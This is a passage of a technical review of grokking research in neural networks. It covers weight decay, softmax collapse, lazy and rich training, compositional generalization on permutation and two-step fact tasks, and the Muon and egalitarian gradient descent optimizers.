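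The theory also predicted that a network could lose the algorithm after learning it, which Varma and colleagues call ungrokking. They trained networks on all 12,769 sums and then continued training on subsets of 390 to 1,494 sums, with ten runs at each of seven sizes. On the smallest subsets, accuracy on the other sums, all of which the networks had seen in the first stage, fell from 100% to almost zero, while training accuracy stayed perfect. The drop occurred within a narrow range of subset sizes that was almost the same at every strength of weight decay. The same held for most of nine other tasks. This is strong evidence for the efficiency argument, because the second stage added no new examples that could have overwritten the algorithm.

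Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient. Of 200 runs trained on 1,500 to 2,050 sums, at least six ended with middling held-out accuracy. In one run, held-out accuracy stayed near 55% for ten million epochs before rising to 100%.

The critical size also depends on where training starts. Networks that had already learned the algorithm kept about 70% held-out accuracy when trained further on only 800 to 1,000 sums, whereas a network that started from random weights needed about 2,000 to reach the same level. Comparing efficiencies alone would not predict this difference, and Varma and colleagues conclude that the path training takes affects which circuits a network finds.

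### Fitting first, then shrinking

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, turn the slow shift into a theorem. They study gradient descent in the limit of very small steps:

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ) − λθ

When λ is very small, training has two stages. In the first, the weights follow almost the same path as they would without decay, until they fit the data. In the second, which takes time proportional to 1/λ, the weights move along the set of weights that fit the data. The loss gradient cancels the part of the decay that would worsen the fit and leaves the part that points along this set, so the norm falls as fast as it can while the weights still fit the data.

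If the 101-weight model starts as a pure table, its answer on an unseen example grows as

s = 0.99 (1 − e^(−λt))

where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.01 and λ = 0.001, s reaches half of its final value after about 69,000 steps and 90% of it after about 230,000. The model fits the training data almost perfectly throughout. What shrinks is the leftover weight q that Sager and colleagues measured. A classifier can turn such a smooth slide into a sudden jump in accuracy, because an answer counts as correct as soon as its logit takes the lead.

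The theorem assumes that the loss is smooth, that the weights fitting the training data form a smooth surface, and that the loss curves upward in every direction off that surface. It also assumes that the weights would stay bounded if trained without decay. This rules out most grokking experiments, because they use cross-entropy on data that the network can fit perfectly, where the weights would grow forever. The theorem also does not guarantee better held-out accuracy, because a smaller norm helps only if the small-norm fits are the ones that generalize.

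Boursier and colleagues hid half the entries of a 20 × 20 table of numbers with a simple, rank-3 structure, then trained a model on the other half. The model could represent tables of up to rank 10. It soon fitted the visible entries, but its error on the hidden ones stayed high. Much later, weight decay shrank all but three of its singular values toward zero, and the model recovered the hidden entries.

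The right momentum can make the slow stage much shorter. In *Fast Generalization after Interpolation via Critically Damped Momentum Optimization*, Muscarnera, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues (2026) first fit the data without decay, then switch on decay with momentum β = 1 − 2√(αλ). This setting shrinks the leftover weight as fast as possible without making it oscillate. The number of steps then scales with 1/√(αλ) instead of 1/(αλ). For the values above, that means hundreds of steps instead of 100,000, provided the loss near the fit is close to quadratic. On modular addition, their method converged faster than standard optimizers.

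### How much decay does a network need?

Manir and Rupa varied weight decay on addition modulo 97, training on 20% of the pairs for up to 400,000 steps. They used SGD for a four-layer network and AdamW for a one-layer transformer, with three runs per setting. The delay in the table is the number of steps between reaching 99% training accuracy and 99% held-out accuracy, averaged over the runs that reached both.

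| Optimizer | Decay λ | Runs that grokked | Mean delay | λ × delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | – | – |
| SGD | 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 | 19 |
| SGD | 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 | 22 |
| SGD | 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,333 | 23 |
| SGD | 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,333 | 25 |
| SGD | 0.002 and 0.005 | 0 of 3 each | – | – |
| AdamW | 0.01 | 0 of 3 | – | – |
| AdamW | 0.1 | 3 of 3 | 202,667 | 20,267 |
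| AdamW | 0.5 | 3 of 3 | 35,333 | 17,667 |
| AdamW | 1 | 3 of 3 | 44,000 | 44,000 |
| AdamW | 2 | 3 of 3 | 65,333 | 130,667 |
| AdamW | 5 | 3 of 3 | 24,000 | 120,000 |

With SGD, the delay is almost exactly proportional to 1/λ, as the theorem predicts, even though these networks were trained with cross-entropy. Manir and Rupa describe a narrow range of decay strengths in which grokking occurs, but the lower end of that range may only reflect when they stopped training. At λ = 0.00001, the same relationship implies a delay of about two million steps, five times their training limit. The upper end reflects a real failure to learn, since at λ = 0.002 the network did not reach 99% training accuracy within 60,000 steps.

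With AdamW, the delay stops scaling as 1/λ once λ exceeds 0.5. Manir and Rupa name 5 as the best value for the transformer, but the evidence is weak. Their five runs at λ = 5 had a mean delay of 50,800 steps, the same as their five runs at λ = 1. They also stress that AdamW's best value is 5,000 times that of SGD, but much of this gap comes from the learning rates and momentum. When both are taken into account, decay removes about 0.03% of each weight per step at the best SGD setting and 0.5% with AdamW at λ = 5, 17 times as much.

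The largest usable decay also depends on the network. With SGD at λ = 0.002 and a learning rate of 0.01, the two-layer network from Manir and Rupa's main example grokked in four of five runs, while a four-layer network of the same width did not fit even the training data in any of five. When they replaced the four-layer network's GELU activation function, two of five runs grokked with ReLU and three of five with tanh. A wider four-layer GELU network with a quarter of the decay and a higher learning rate grokked every time.

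An earlier explanation for this pattern is that a network generalizes only when its weight norm is the right size. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) plotted loss against weight norm. Training loss was typically L-shaped, falling and then staying low as the norm grew, while held-out loss was U-shaped, with a minimum at an intermediate norm. A network with large weights can therefore fit its training data long before weight decay shrinks them to the norm where it generalizes. Using this idea, they produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and removed it on algorithmic tasks.

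Manir and Rupa's measurements only partly support this idea. In five networks of the same width, the root-mean-square weight at the moment of grokking was between 0.016 and 0.025, which they interpret as a common threshold. But the lowest and highest values came from the same transformer design, with λ = 5 and λ = 1, and a fixed threshold would not change with the strength of weight decay.

### What AdamW minimizes

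In gradient descent, weight decay is equivalent to adding the penalty λ‖θ‖²/2 to the loss. The same is true of coupled decay in Adam, which adds λθ to the gradient before rescaling it. In both cases, training can stop only where ∇L + λθ = 0, which is the condition for a minimum of the penalized loss. Adam's rescaling changes the path training takes but not the points where it can stop.

Decoupled decay changes the resting points themselves. In AdamW, the rescaled gradient step must balance the decay αλθ. The rescaled step is at most about α for a steady gradient, so no weight can settle at a size above 1/λ. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, prove that if AdamW converges, it reaches a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for the following problem:

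minimize L(θ), subject to |θᵢ| ≤ 1/λ for every weight

The proof assumes that each training step uses the whole dataset, that β₁ is no larger than β₂, and that the learning rate never rises and does not shrink too quickly. Under these conditions, AdamW minimizes the original loss subject to a limit on the size of the largest weight, rather than on the sum of squared weights.

In the 101-weight example, this limit does not favor the rule. With λ = 1, it allows every exact fit from the pure table to the pure rule. Raising λ to 2 limits each weight to at most 0.5, so the only exact fit has s and every wᵢ equal to 0.5, and half of each answer comes from the table.

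This leaves a gap in the efficiency argument, because Varma and colleagues derived their predictions from the penalized loss but tested them with AdamW. The predictions still held, possibly because most weights stay far below AdamW's limit. In Manir and Rupa's transformers, the typical weight at grokking was 0.025 when the limit was 1, and 0.016 when the limit was 0.2. Adam takes full-sized steps only while a gradient keeps its sign. If the gradient fluctuates, the steps partly cancel, and decay can hold the weight well below the limit.

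### Learning the algorithm without decay

Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete because networks can grok without weight decay. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* examines why this is rare. Its experiments show that networks usually fail to grok without it because of softmax collapse, the rounding error that sets the gradient for the correct answer to zero.

Prieto and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. With enough data, held-out accuracy rose until the collapse began. The rise stopped later when they computed the softmax in 64-bit numbers, and earlier in 16-bit numbers. With 40% of the pairs, the collapse came before any improvement, so the network appeared to have only memorized. When they removed the learning signal for the correct answers from a network partway through generalizing, its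 progress stopped in much the same way.

To prevent the collapse, they replaced the exponential in softmax with a function that grows much more slowly:

s(x) = x + 1 if x ≥ 0, and 1/(1 − x) if x < 0

A logit of 20 then contributes 21 to the sum instead of 485 million. With this function, called StableMax, the network grokked without decay when trained on 40% of the pairs, even though its weight norm rose substantially. Its output weights were also concentrated on a few frequencies, as in networks trained with decay. Grokking therefore does not require the norm to fall.

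StableMax changes both the loss and the rounding, so this result alone cannot separate their effects. The corrected softmax of Barron and colleagues keeps the usual loss, and it also allowed held-out accuracy to keep rising without weight decay in the experiment described earlier. This softmax stays accurate until the exponentials become too small for the number format to represent. *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026) treats this underflow as a separate kind of softmax collapse.

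Prieto and colleagues then asked why the logits grow so large. Once a network answers all its training questions correctly, it can lower the loss simply by scaling up its weights, which changes its confidence but not its answers. They found that the updates increasingly pointed in this direction, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 in the output layers (1 would be perfect alignment). Their optimizer, ⊥Grad, removes this part of the gradient g:

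g⊥ = g − (θ·g / θ·θ) θ

This rule keeps only the part of the gradient at right angles to the weights. A transformer trained with the rule, using SGD and no weight decay, reached 100% held-out accuracy on subtraction modulo 113 within 400 steps, without memorizing first. On addition, the AdamW version of the rule was faster than the best setting of ordinary weight decay.

This result is hard to reconcile with any account in which the norm has to fall. Each step in the SGD version of ⊥Grad is at right angles to the weights, so by Pythagoras' theorem it can never reduce their norm. But the result does fit the efficiency explanation. If the network cannot gain confidence by scaling up its weights, training has to find weights that produce larger leads at nearly the same norm. Weight decay and ⊥Grad would then be two ways of favoring efficient circuits.

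These methods are less useful outside small arithmetic tasks. On the ImageNet photographs, StableMax lowered accuracy from 69.3% to 65.9%, and ⊥Grad lowered it to 69.0%. GPT-2 small, a language model, had the correct next token among its top five guesses 60.5% of the time. StableMax lowered this to 51.9%, and ⊥Grad lowered it to 59.6%. ⊥Grad did raise accuracy on the CIFAR-100 photographs, from 60.0% to 62.7%.

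### From fixed to learned features

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, explain the delay without referring to the norm at all. In what they call lazy training, the weights move so little that the network f behaves as if it were linear in them:

f(θ, x) ≈ f(θ₀, x) + ∇f(θ₀, x) · (θ − θ₀)

In lazy training, the network only recombines the features it had at its random start, θ₀. This can be enough to fit the training data but not to generalize. In rich training, the features themselves change. On this account, grokking occurs when a network first fits its data lazily and only later learns useful features.

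Kumar and colleagues' main example is a regression task whose answer is the square of a weighted sum of the inputs. The network began fitting the data with its initial features, which mostly represent linear functions. This raised the held-out error, which fell only after the features had aligned with the task. The network was trained with plain gradient descent without weight decay, and its weight norm rose. Yet Boursier and colleagues wrote two years later that, to their knowledge, grokking cannot occur in regression without weight decay. The two are compatible if the training loss in Kumar and colleagues' network was low but not yet zero, since a gradient then remains to change the features.

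Kumar and colleagues also reported grokking without weight decay on addition modulo 23, again with a rising weight norm. They trained on 90% of the pairs, so a lookup table that treats a + b and b + a as the same entry could answer about 86% of the held-out pairs. The experiment is therefore a weaker test of whether the network learned the algorithm than experiments with less training data.

Their more informative test multiplies the network's output by a constant. A large constant keeps training lazy, because tiny weight changes can fit the data, while a small one forces the features to change early. Reducing the constant removed the delay on images of handwritten digits without changing the starting weight norm, and it also removed the delay in the transformer setup of Nanda and colleagues. Large starting weights may therefore delay generalization mainly because they make training lazy,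 which would also explain the *Omnigrok* results.

This constant does not replace weight decay, however. When Prieto and colleagues varied it without weight decay, this changed the delay in shallow networks with a squared-error loss, which generalize anyway. In deeper networks, or with cross-entropy, no value led to grokking.

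## When does training combine steps instead of memorizing combinations?

Unlike a sum modulo 97, which takes a single operation, a compositional task requires applying several learned steps in sequence. A network can either learn each step once or memorize the result of every combination. Experimenters tell the two apart by testing the network on familiar steps in combinations that never occur in training. Weight decay, the size of the starting weights, and the choice of training examples all have a large effect on which one the network does.

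### The anchor-function task

Suppose there are 16 keys and 8 operations, called anchors. Each operation is a fixed, random permutation of the keys. The network receives a key and two operations and has to apply the operations in order. If operation A turns key 3 into key 11, and operation B turns key 11 into key 6, the answer to "3, A, B" is 6. The training data never include the intermediate result, 11.

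The 8 operations form 64 ordered pairs, so a complete table has 64 × 16 = 1,024 entries. The steps need only 8 × 16 = 128 entries, or 256 if the network stores separate copies for the first and second positions. Ali (2026), in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, trained small transformers on 45 of the pairs with all 16 keys (720 questions) and tested them on the other 19 pairs (304 questions). Every operation occurs in some of the training pairs, so a network that has learned the steps can answer the test questions, but a table of the training pairs has no entries for them.

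### Smaller starting weights and stronger decay

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, used an earlier version of the task, in which the four operations are +5, +1, −2 and −8. Each input is a row of nine symbols, and the answer depends only on the key and the two operations right after it. For example, the key 23 followed by +5 and +1 gives 29. The researchers kept two of the 16 pairs of operations out of training, −2 followed by −8 and the reverse. They trained a ten-layer transformer on 900,000 examples with AdamW, varying the size of the starting weights and the strength of weight decay.

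With decay fixed at 0.01, the outcome depended on the size of the starting weights. Networks with the largest starting weights memorized their examples and often failed even on familiar pairs with new inputs. Networks with intermediate starting weights handled new inputs for the 14 familiar pairs but failed on the two unseen ones. They had learned 14 separate operations, such as "+6" for +5 followed by +1, without breaking them into steps. Networks with the smallest starting weights also got the unseen pairs right. Stronger decay shifted the results in the same direction as smaller starting weights.

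To see whether the successful networks had learned the first step separately, Zhang and colleagues blocked the information about the second operation in a smaller, two-layer network. They compared inputs with the same intermediate result, such as 23 + 5 and 27 + 1. These inputs produced similar internal vectors in a network that could answer the unseen pairs, but not in one that could answer only the familiar pairs. This is good evidence for a reusable first step, but it does not show that the network applies the operations in sequence. Because additions can be done in any order, a network could add both numbers to the key at once, a possibility that Ali's permutations rule out.

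A network that combines steps should also have trouble with exceptions. Zhang and colleagues changed the answers for some pairs so that they no longer followed from the single additions. The more exceptions there were, the longer networks with small starting weights took to fit the data. Networks with large starting weights took about equally long regardless of the number of exceptions, as expected if they were memorizing each pair anyway.

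Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, isolated the effect of weight decay on the same task. They trained a two-layer transformer twice with AdamW, once without decay and once with λ = 0.8, using the same large starting weights and the same data. The run with decay reached much higher accuracy on the unseen pairs. With only one run per setting, the experiment does not show how reliable the difference is.

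In the run with decay, many rows of the matrices that control attention ended up pointing in the same few directions. Xu and colleagues call this condensation and explain it with a much simpler network of 200 neurons, which they fitted to four data points by gradient descent. The network fitted the points within about 450 steps, but its held-out error fell late, as in grokking. The weights kept shrinking until about step 16,000, and by step 80,000 all the neurons that still responded to the data pointed in just a few directions.

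In this explanation, weight decay always leaves a small training error, which pulls the neurons toward a few directions. As the weights shrink, the error grows and the pull becomes stronger. Neurons that point in the same direction act as a single neuron, so the network computes a simpler function. Xu and colleagues observed this alignment in the transformer but did not derive it.

### A grid of starting scales and decay strengths

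Ali trained two-layer networks of width 64 with AdamW. The starting weights were random, with a standard deviation of γ/√d, where d is the number of inputs to the layer and γ is the starting scale. (Zhang and colleagues use γ for an exponent, so in their work a larger γ means smaller weights.) Ali tested every combination of six starting scales and six decay strengths (λ), with three runs each. Without decay, held-out accuracy was between 13% and 17% at every starting scale. The best result was 90%, at γ = 0.8 and λ = 0.001.

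A further set of experiments at γ = 0.8 used eight runs per decay strength:

| Decay λ | Effective number of directions, a fifth of the way through training | Final held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.4 | 14% |
| 0.0003 | 38.2 | 68% |
| 0.001 | 32.5 | 93% |
| 0.003 | 25.6 | 28% |
| 0.01 | 21.6 | 11% |

The middle column is (Σσ)²/Σσ², where σ are the singular values of a matrix that determines what information attention passes on. It is 1 if the matrix uses a single direction and 64 if it uses all of them equally. Stronger decay steadily reduced this number, but accuracy was highest at intermediate decay. Condensation helps only up to a point, because a network with too few directions cannot represent the eight different permutations.

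A uniform guess among 16 keys is right only 6.25% of the time, and on 304 questions guessing would rarely score above about 9%. The 15% that Ali describes as chance level is therefore slightly better than guessing. The networks without decay had perhaps learned a little structure that also applies to unseen pairs, but they were still far from having learned the steps.

The actual strength of weight decay in these runs is uncertain. Under Ali's formula, with a learning rate of 0.003, weight decay of λ = 0.001 removes less than 5% of each weight over 15,000 steps, which seems far too little to raise accuracy from 14% to 93%. If the code left out the learning rate, each step would remove 0.1% of each weight, the same as in many grokking experiments with AdamW.

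Ali concludes that a moderate starting scale makes success more likely than a small one, which differs from the effect Zhang and colleagues reported. Ali trained 12 networks at each of several scales, applying decay for a quarter of training. At γ = 1.1, every network reached at least 84%, with a mean of 97%. At γ = 0.7, all 12 exceeded 50%, with a mean of 85%. At γ = 0.5, only 8 exceeded 50%, and the other 4 ended between 18% and 27%.

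This does not refute the earlier result, because the experiments differ in too many ways. Zhang and colleagues trained a much deeper network than Ali's, using 900,000 examples of additions rather than 720 examples of permutations. Their small starting weights were also smaller than any in Ali's 12-run comparison. At a width of 64, the exponent of 0.8 that gave a step-by-step solution in their two-layer network would correspond to γ = 0.29 on Ali's scale. But the disagreement means that shrinking the starting weights does not always make a network learn steps.

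### Does the timing of decay matter?

Ali's main claim concerns timing. In a training run of 20,000 steps at γ = 0.8, decay of 0.004 from step 5,000 to step 10,000 led to 93% held-out accuracy. Decay of 0.001 throughout training, which adds up to the same total, led to 91%. The same 5,000 steps of decay at the very start led to only 15%, the same as no decay at all. Ali repeated the comparison with other random starts, with SGD (with momentum) and with a four-layer network:

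| When decay was active | Two layers, AdamW | The same with new runs | Two layers, SGD | Four layers, AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 15% | 12% | 32% | 10% |
| Middle of training | 93% | 94% | 99% | 50% |
| Throughout, at a quarter of the strength | 91% | 77% | 52% | 15% |

Each figure is the mean of three runs, except the 50% for four layers, which averages three runs for each of three windows. Early decay failed and later decay succeeded in every column. The comparison between a window and constant decay is less certain, because constant decay gave 91% in one set of runs and 77% in another with the same settings. The standard deviation in the second set was 27 percentage points. The 93% and 91% in the first column therefore show only that decay during a quarter of training can be enough.

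The results with SGD show that a network can learn the steps without Adam's adaptive step sizes. They do not show which optimizer is better at it, because the learning rate was 0.1 for SGD and 0.003 for AdamW. If weight decay was multiplied by the learning rate, as in Ali's formula, it was 33 times as strong per update with SGD.

Ali also claims that the critical period has a sharp boundary. Mean accuracy rose from 15% to 61% when decay started at step 100 instead of step 0, and to 93% when it started at step 400. However, the window was always 5,000 steps long, so moving its start from 0 to 100 also moved its end from 5,000 to 5,100. The improvement could come from the absence of decay in the first 100 steps or from the added decay between steps 5,000 and 5,100. Separating these effects would require moving only one end of the window.

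The early steps are the more likely cause, perhaps because decay has a strong effect during them. At this starting scale, constant decay of 0.003 already reduced held-out accuracy to 28%, and the decay inside the window was stronger. Decay that acts from the first step may prevent the network from learning much until step 5,000, after which the network memorizes freely. A network that first trains for a few hundred steps might build up weights that can withstand the decay. A hundred steps cover each training question about 18 times. Ali argues instead that early decay has no effect because it shrinks the beginnings of the table and of the step-by-step solution equally. Training accuracy during the early window would help decide between these explanations.

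There is no sharp boundary at the other end. Decay windows that started anywhere from step 2,500 to step 12,500 gave 85 to 93%, and decay in the last quarter of training still gave 74%. The paper's list of contributions gives 15% for this last result, which contradicts its results section. Decay that begins after 15,000 steps can thus still move the network most of the way from memorized pairs to reusable steps.

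The paper's theory does not settle the question either. It uses a simplified model with a separate matrix for each pair, which together act as the lookup table, and two shared matrices meant to carry out the steps. The gradient for each shared matrix contains the other as a factor, so the shared part learns slowly when the starting weights are small. That is a plausible reason for memorization to come first. But the shared part produces one fixed vector for each key and multiplies it by a number that depends on the pair. For a given key, it can therefore favor at most two answers across all 64 pairs, which is too few to carry out the permutations.

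Ali did not find the same effect on two other tasks he tested. On addition modulo 67, constant decay brought held-out accuracy to 95% after about 700 steps. Decay applied only from 10% to 60% of the way through training took about 3,500 steps to get there. Both schedules ended near 100%, so the difference in timing affected only how soon the network generalized. Ali tried only one window on this task, so the experiment does not show what decay at the very start would do.

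The other task was SCAN, a set of commands such as "jump twice" that the network has to translate into a sequence of actions. In the version Ali used, "jump" appears only on its own in training, and the test commands combine it with other words. No network produced a single fully correct sequence, with or without decay. Zhang and colleagues found better results on SCAN with small starting weights and strong decay, but they held out combinations of "turn left". That is an easier test, because the action for turning left also occurs in other commands, such as "walk left". They changed the starting weights and the decay together, so their result does not show how much each contributed.

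### Two-step questions about facts

Language models have a similar problem combining facts. A model may have learned that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964, yet fail to give the year Barack's wife was born unless it writes out the intermediate step. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, studied this with 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities. They trained an eight-layer transformer on all the single facts and on some of the two-step questions that follow from them, using AdamW with a weight decay of 0.1. They kept 5% of the facts out of all the two-step training questions.

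In one experiment, the training data contained 7.2 two-step questions for each fact. The transformer fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. By then, its accuracy on held-out combinations of 95% of the facts had never exceeded 9.2%. That accuracy approached 100% after about 50 times as many steps. On combinations of the remaining 5% of the facts, accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

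Wang and colleagues studied how the network computed its answers by replacing one internal vector at a time with the corresponding vector from a slightly different question and checking whether the answer changed. In the final network, the lower layers use "Barack" and "wife" to find Michelle, and the upper layers use Michelle and "born in" to find the year. Before the network generalized, replacing the vector for Michelle had little effect on the answer, so the network was probably recalling whole combinations. The effect grew during grokking.

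This circuit also explains the failure on the remaining 5%, because the upper layers need their own copy of every fact used in the second step. Training does not reward storing a second copy of a fact that never occurs as a second step. Transformers that share weights between layers do not need the second copy, and Wang and colleagues found that such a variant did better. When the task was to compare two people's ages, the ordinary transformer succeeded even with facts it had only seen on their own, because it retrieved both ages in the same lower layers.

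Having more two-step questions per fact greatly shortened the delay. With 18 questions per fact, the transformer reached 96.7% on held-out combinations before it had finished fitting the training data. Adding more entities while keeping this ratio fixed did not change the delay. The efficiency argument explains why the ratio matters. With nine questions per fact, a network that memorizes everything must store ten answers per fact, whereas the two-step circuit stores at most two copies of each fact, however many questions there are. Stronger weight decay also shortened the delay, as expected from the same argument.

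### The same circuit without the wait

There are other ways to get this circuit besides long training. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a transformer with shared weights, which can learn to combine even facts that training never combines. With 18 two-step questions per ordinary fact, the model fitted the training data after about 100,000 training steps. After another 200,000, its middle layers regularly contained the correct intermediate entity for the unseen combinations. Its final answers became reliable only after about a million steps.

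He and colleagues then added training questions that combined each neglected fact in the test with an ordinary one, for both positions, but still kept the test combinations out of training. The network now learned to answer the test questions within 300,000 steps, and every correct answer went through the right intermediate entity. So the fast and slow networks computed their answers in the same way. He and colleagues conclude that the circuit forms early and that the long grokking phase connects the neglected facts to it.

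Accuracy can also rise late in a network that lacks this circuit. When He and colleagues added only the questions with a neglected fact in the second position, held-out accuracy rose late, but they did not find the intermediate entity in the middle layers. They searched by decoding each internal vector as if it were the network's output, which could miss an entity stored in another form. Their interpretation is supported by a second test, in which they trained the networks further on 2,000 new facts. The network without a visible intermediate step memorized the new facts but could not combine them with old ones.

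Even the networks with the circuit had not learned a fully general rule. They could combine a new fact with an old one almost immediately if the new fact came first, but if it came second, they found the right intermediate entity and not the answer. To use new facts in the second position, they needed either another long phase of training or many more examples.

### A small addition to the training data

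Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, found that adding a very simple kind of example to the training data can be enough to make transformers combine facts. Transformers trained only on single facts could not combine them to answer two-step questions. Lin and colleagues then added one example for every intermediate entity, with the entity as both the question and the answer, so "Michelle" gives "Michelle". In the simplest setting, transformers of three modern designs then answered nearly all of the two-step questions. When some of the new examples were left out or mislabeled, accuracy fell roughly in proportion.

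These examples teach the network that Michelle as an answer and Michelle as part of a question are the same entity. Lin and colleagues analyzed this effect in a simplified model where each input symbol adds a fixed score to every possible answer. The new examples make "Michelle" raise the score of "Michelle", and the single facts make it raise the score of "1964". Training on Barack's wife makes "Barack" raise the score of "Michelle". The simplest matrix of scores that does all this reuses the pattern for Michelle in the row for Barack, so "Barack" also slightly raises the score of "1964". In a two-step question, "born in" raises the scores of all years, and the small addition from "Barack" makes 1964 the highest-scoring year.

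This gives the right answer, but the model never identifies Barack's wife. The shortcut fails if Barack also has a mother and a teacher with different birth years, because "Barack" then raises the scores of several years. Accuracy fell in both the simplified model and the full transformers as Lin and colleagues increased the number of such relations from one to nine, which suggests that the full transformers relied on much the same shortcut.

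Smaller starting weights or stronger weight decay recovered much of the lost accuracy. They also brought the internal vector for "Barack's wife" closer to the one for "Michelle", as a two-step computation requires. So on this more complex version of the task, the extra examples and the regularization worked together.

The choice of optimizer might also affect the shortcut. Lin and colleagues prove that the shortcut appears when training leads to the score matrix with the smallest sum of singular values. Gradient descent tends toward this matrix in their model. The sum is small when different rows share the same few patterns. An optimizer with a different implicit bias might not transfer Michelle's pattern to Barack, but the proof does not cover such optimizers.

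### Data or optimizer?

In Ali's experiments, weight decay alone moved the networks from memorized pairs to reusable steps, with no change to the training questions. For facts that never occurred in a two-step question, the data were decisive. Long training with weight decay did not help the ordinary transformer, but a few more examples per fact made a large difference in both He's and Lin's experiments.

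The two cases differ in what the training questions require. Ali's network needs each permutation in both positions to answer its training questions, so the data already contain everything required for a step-by-step solution. A network can fit these data with a table or with steps, and which one it learns depends on weight decay. The ordinary transformer needs a second copy of the neglected facts, which weight decay cannot create and would tend to erase if the training questions did not use it.

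When a network can learn either to combine steps or to memorize combinations, more data can partly replace stronger regularization. Zhang and colleagues tested this on PrOntoQA, a set of artificial reasoning chains that the network must judge as correct or incorrect. With large starting weights and weak weight decay, the network at first took longer to fit the data as the training set grew. Beyond a certain size, more data shortened the fitting time and improved performance on new chains. The researchers interpret this turning point as the switch from memorizing to applying rules. With small starting weights and strong weight decay, the network learned faster and generalized better from the same amount of data.

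Most of this evidence concerns the strength of decay and the starting weights. Only Ali compared two update rules directly.

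## Does Muon reach the algorithm sooner, and does it keep it?

Several studies compare Muon and AdamW on the same small networks and data, so they test the update rule more directly than the weight-decay experiments do. Networks trained with Muon usually reach high held-out accuracy in fewer steps, but their accuracy often collapses later, sometimes to chance.

### How Muon changes a weight matrix

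Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced Muon in 2024 for the weight matrices in a network's hidden layers. AdamW usually still trains the embeddings, which are the vectors that represent the input symbols, and the readout, the last matrix, which turns the network's internal features into logits. Wang (2026), in *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking*, writes the update of a matrix W with gradient Gₜ in three steps:

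Bₜ = β Bₜ₋₁ + Gₜ

Oₜ = Bₜ after orthogonalization

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − α γ Oₜ

Here B is the momentum, α is the learning rate and γ is a scale factor that depends only on the shape of the matrix. Most versions also apply decoupled weight decay.

Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each multiplied by a singular value that gives its strength. Orthogonalization keeps the patterns and sets every singular value to 1. For example, the momentum matrix with rows (2.05, 1.95) and (1.95, 2.05) combines a strong pattern, which changes all four entries alike, with a weak one, which raises the two diagonal entries and lowers the other two. Their singular values are 4 and 0.1, so gradient descent moves the weights 40 times as far along the strong pattern. Orthogonalization changes the rows to (1, 0) and (0, 1), which moves the weights equally far along both patterns.

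Unlike Muon, which evens out the patterns, Adam evens out the steps of individual weights. All four entries are positive, so sign descent, the simple stand-in for Adam, changes the rows to (1, 1) and (1, 1), and the weak pattern disappears from the update.

Computing singular values exactly is slow, so Muon approximates the result with Newton–Schulz iterations, which need only matrix multiplication. It first divides B by the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Each iteration then replaces the current matrix X by

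aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi (2026), in *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers*, use a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315. The patterns stay the same, and each singular value σ becomes aσ + bσ³ + cσ⁵. In the example, this gives:

| Iterations | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong pattern | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.11 | 0.72 | 1.09 | 0.70 |
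| Weak pattern | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.93 |

After a single iteration, the strong pattern is still eight times as large as the weak one. The usual five iterations remove this imbalance, although they do not bring the patterns' sizes to exactly 1. The division at the start also keeps the update about the same size whether the gradient is large or tiny.

### Egalitarian gradient descent

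Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob (2025), in *Egalitarian Gradient Descent*, derived almost the same update from a theory of grokking. Their rule replaces the gradient G by

(GGᵀ)^(−1/2) G

This method also keeps the patterns and sets their singular values to 1. Unlike Muon, it uses the current gradient rather than the momentum, and in its basic form it computes the singular values exactly.

The theory uses a linear model with two input features. The sign of the first feature is the correct answer. The second is irrelevant and has a small variance ε. The training examples lie far from the boundary between the two answers, so the model gets them right even if it gives the second feature some weight from its random start. The test examples lie closer to the boundary, where this leftover weight causes errors. Gradient descent with learning rate α multiplies the leftover weight by 1 − αε at each step.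 With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, halving the weight takes about 6,900 steps. If the update corrects for the difference in variance, the factor is 1 − α, and halving takes seven steps.

The corrected update in this calculation multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the features' covariance matrix, while the rule in the experiments sets the gradient's singular values to 1. The linear model has only one row of weights, so its gradient has only one singular value, and setting it to 1 would change the length of the step but not its direction. The theory therefore explains why uneven speeds can delay generalization, but it does not prove that egalitarian gradient descent removes the delay.

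A two-layer network trained on half of the pairs for addition modulo 97 reached 95% held-out accuracy after 5,392 epochs with SGD and 116 with the egalitarian rule. A simpler rule that only divides each column of the gradient by its length took 328 epochs. Its epochs were shorter, so it finished in 10.3 seconds, compared with 10.9 for the egalitarian rule and 157 for SGD. Much of the gain on this task did not require orthogonalization, although the simpler rule never reached 95% on one version of sparse parity. Some of the gain may also come from longer steps. The paper lists a single learning rate, 0.7, for the task, and unlike the egalitarian rule's steps, SGD's shrink with the gradient.

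Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob switched back to the ordinary gradient once the network had grokked, so their experiments do not test whether a network keeps the algorithm under the egalitarian rule. Training a two-layer transformer with exact singular values was very unstable, and a rougher approximation made training steadier.

### How much sooner does Muon get there?

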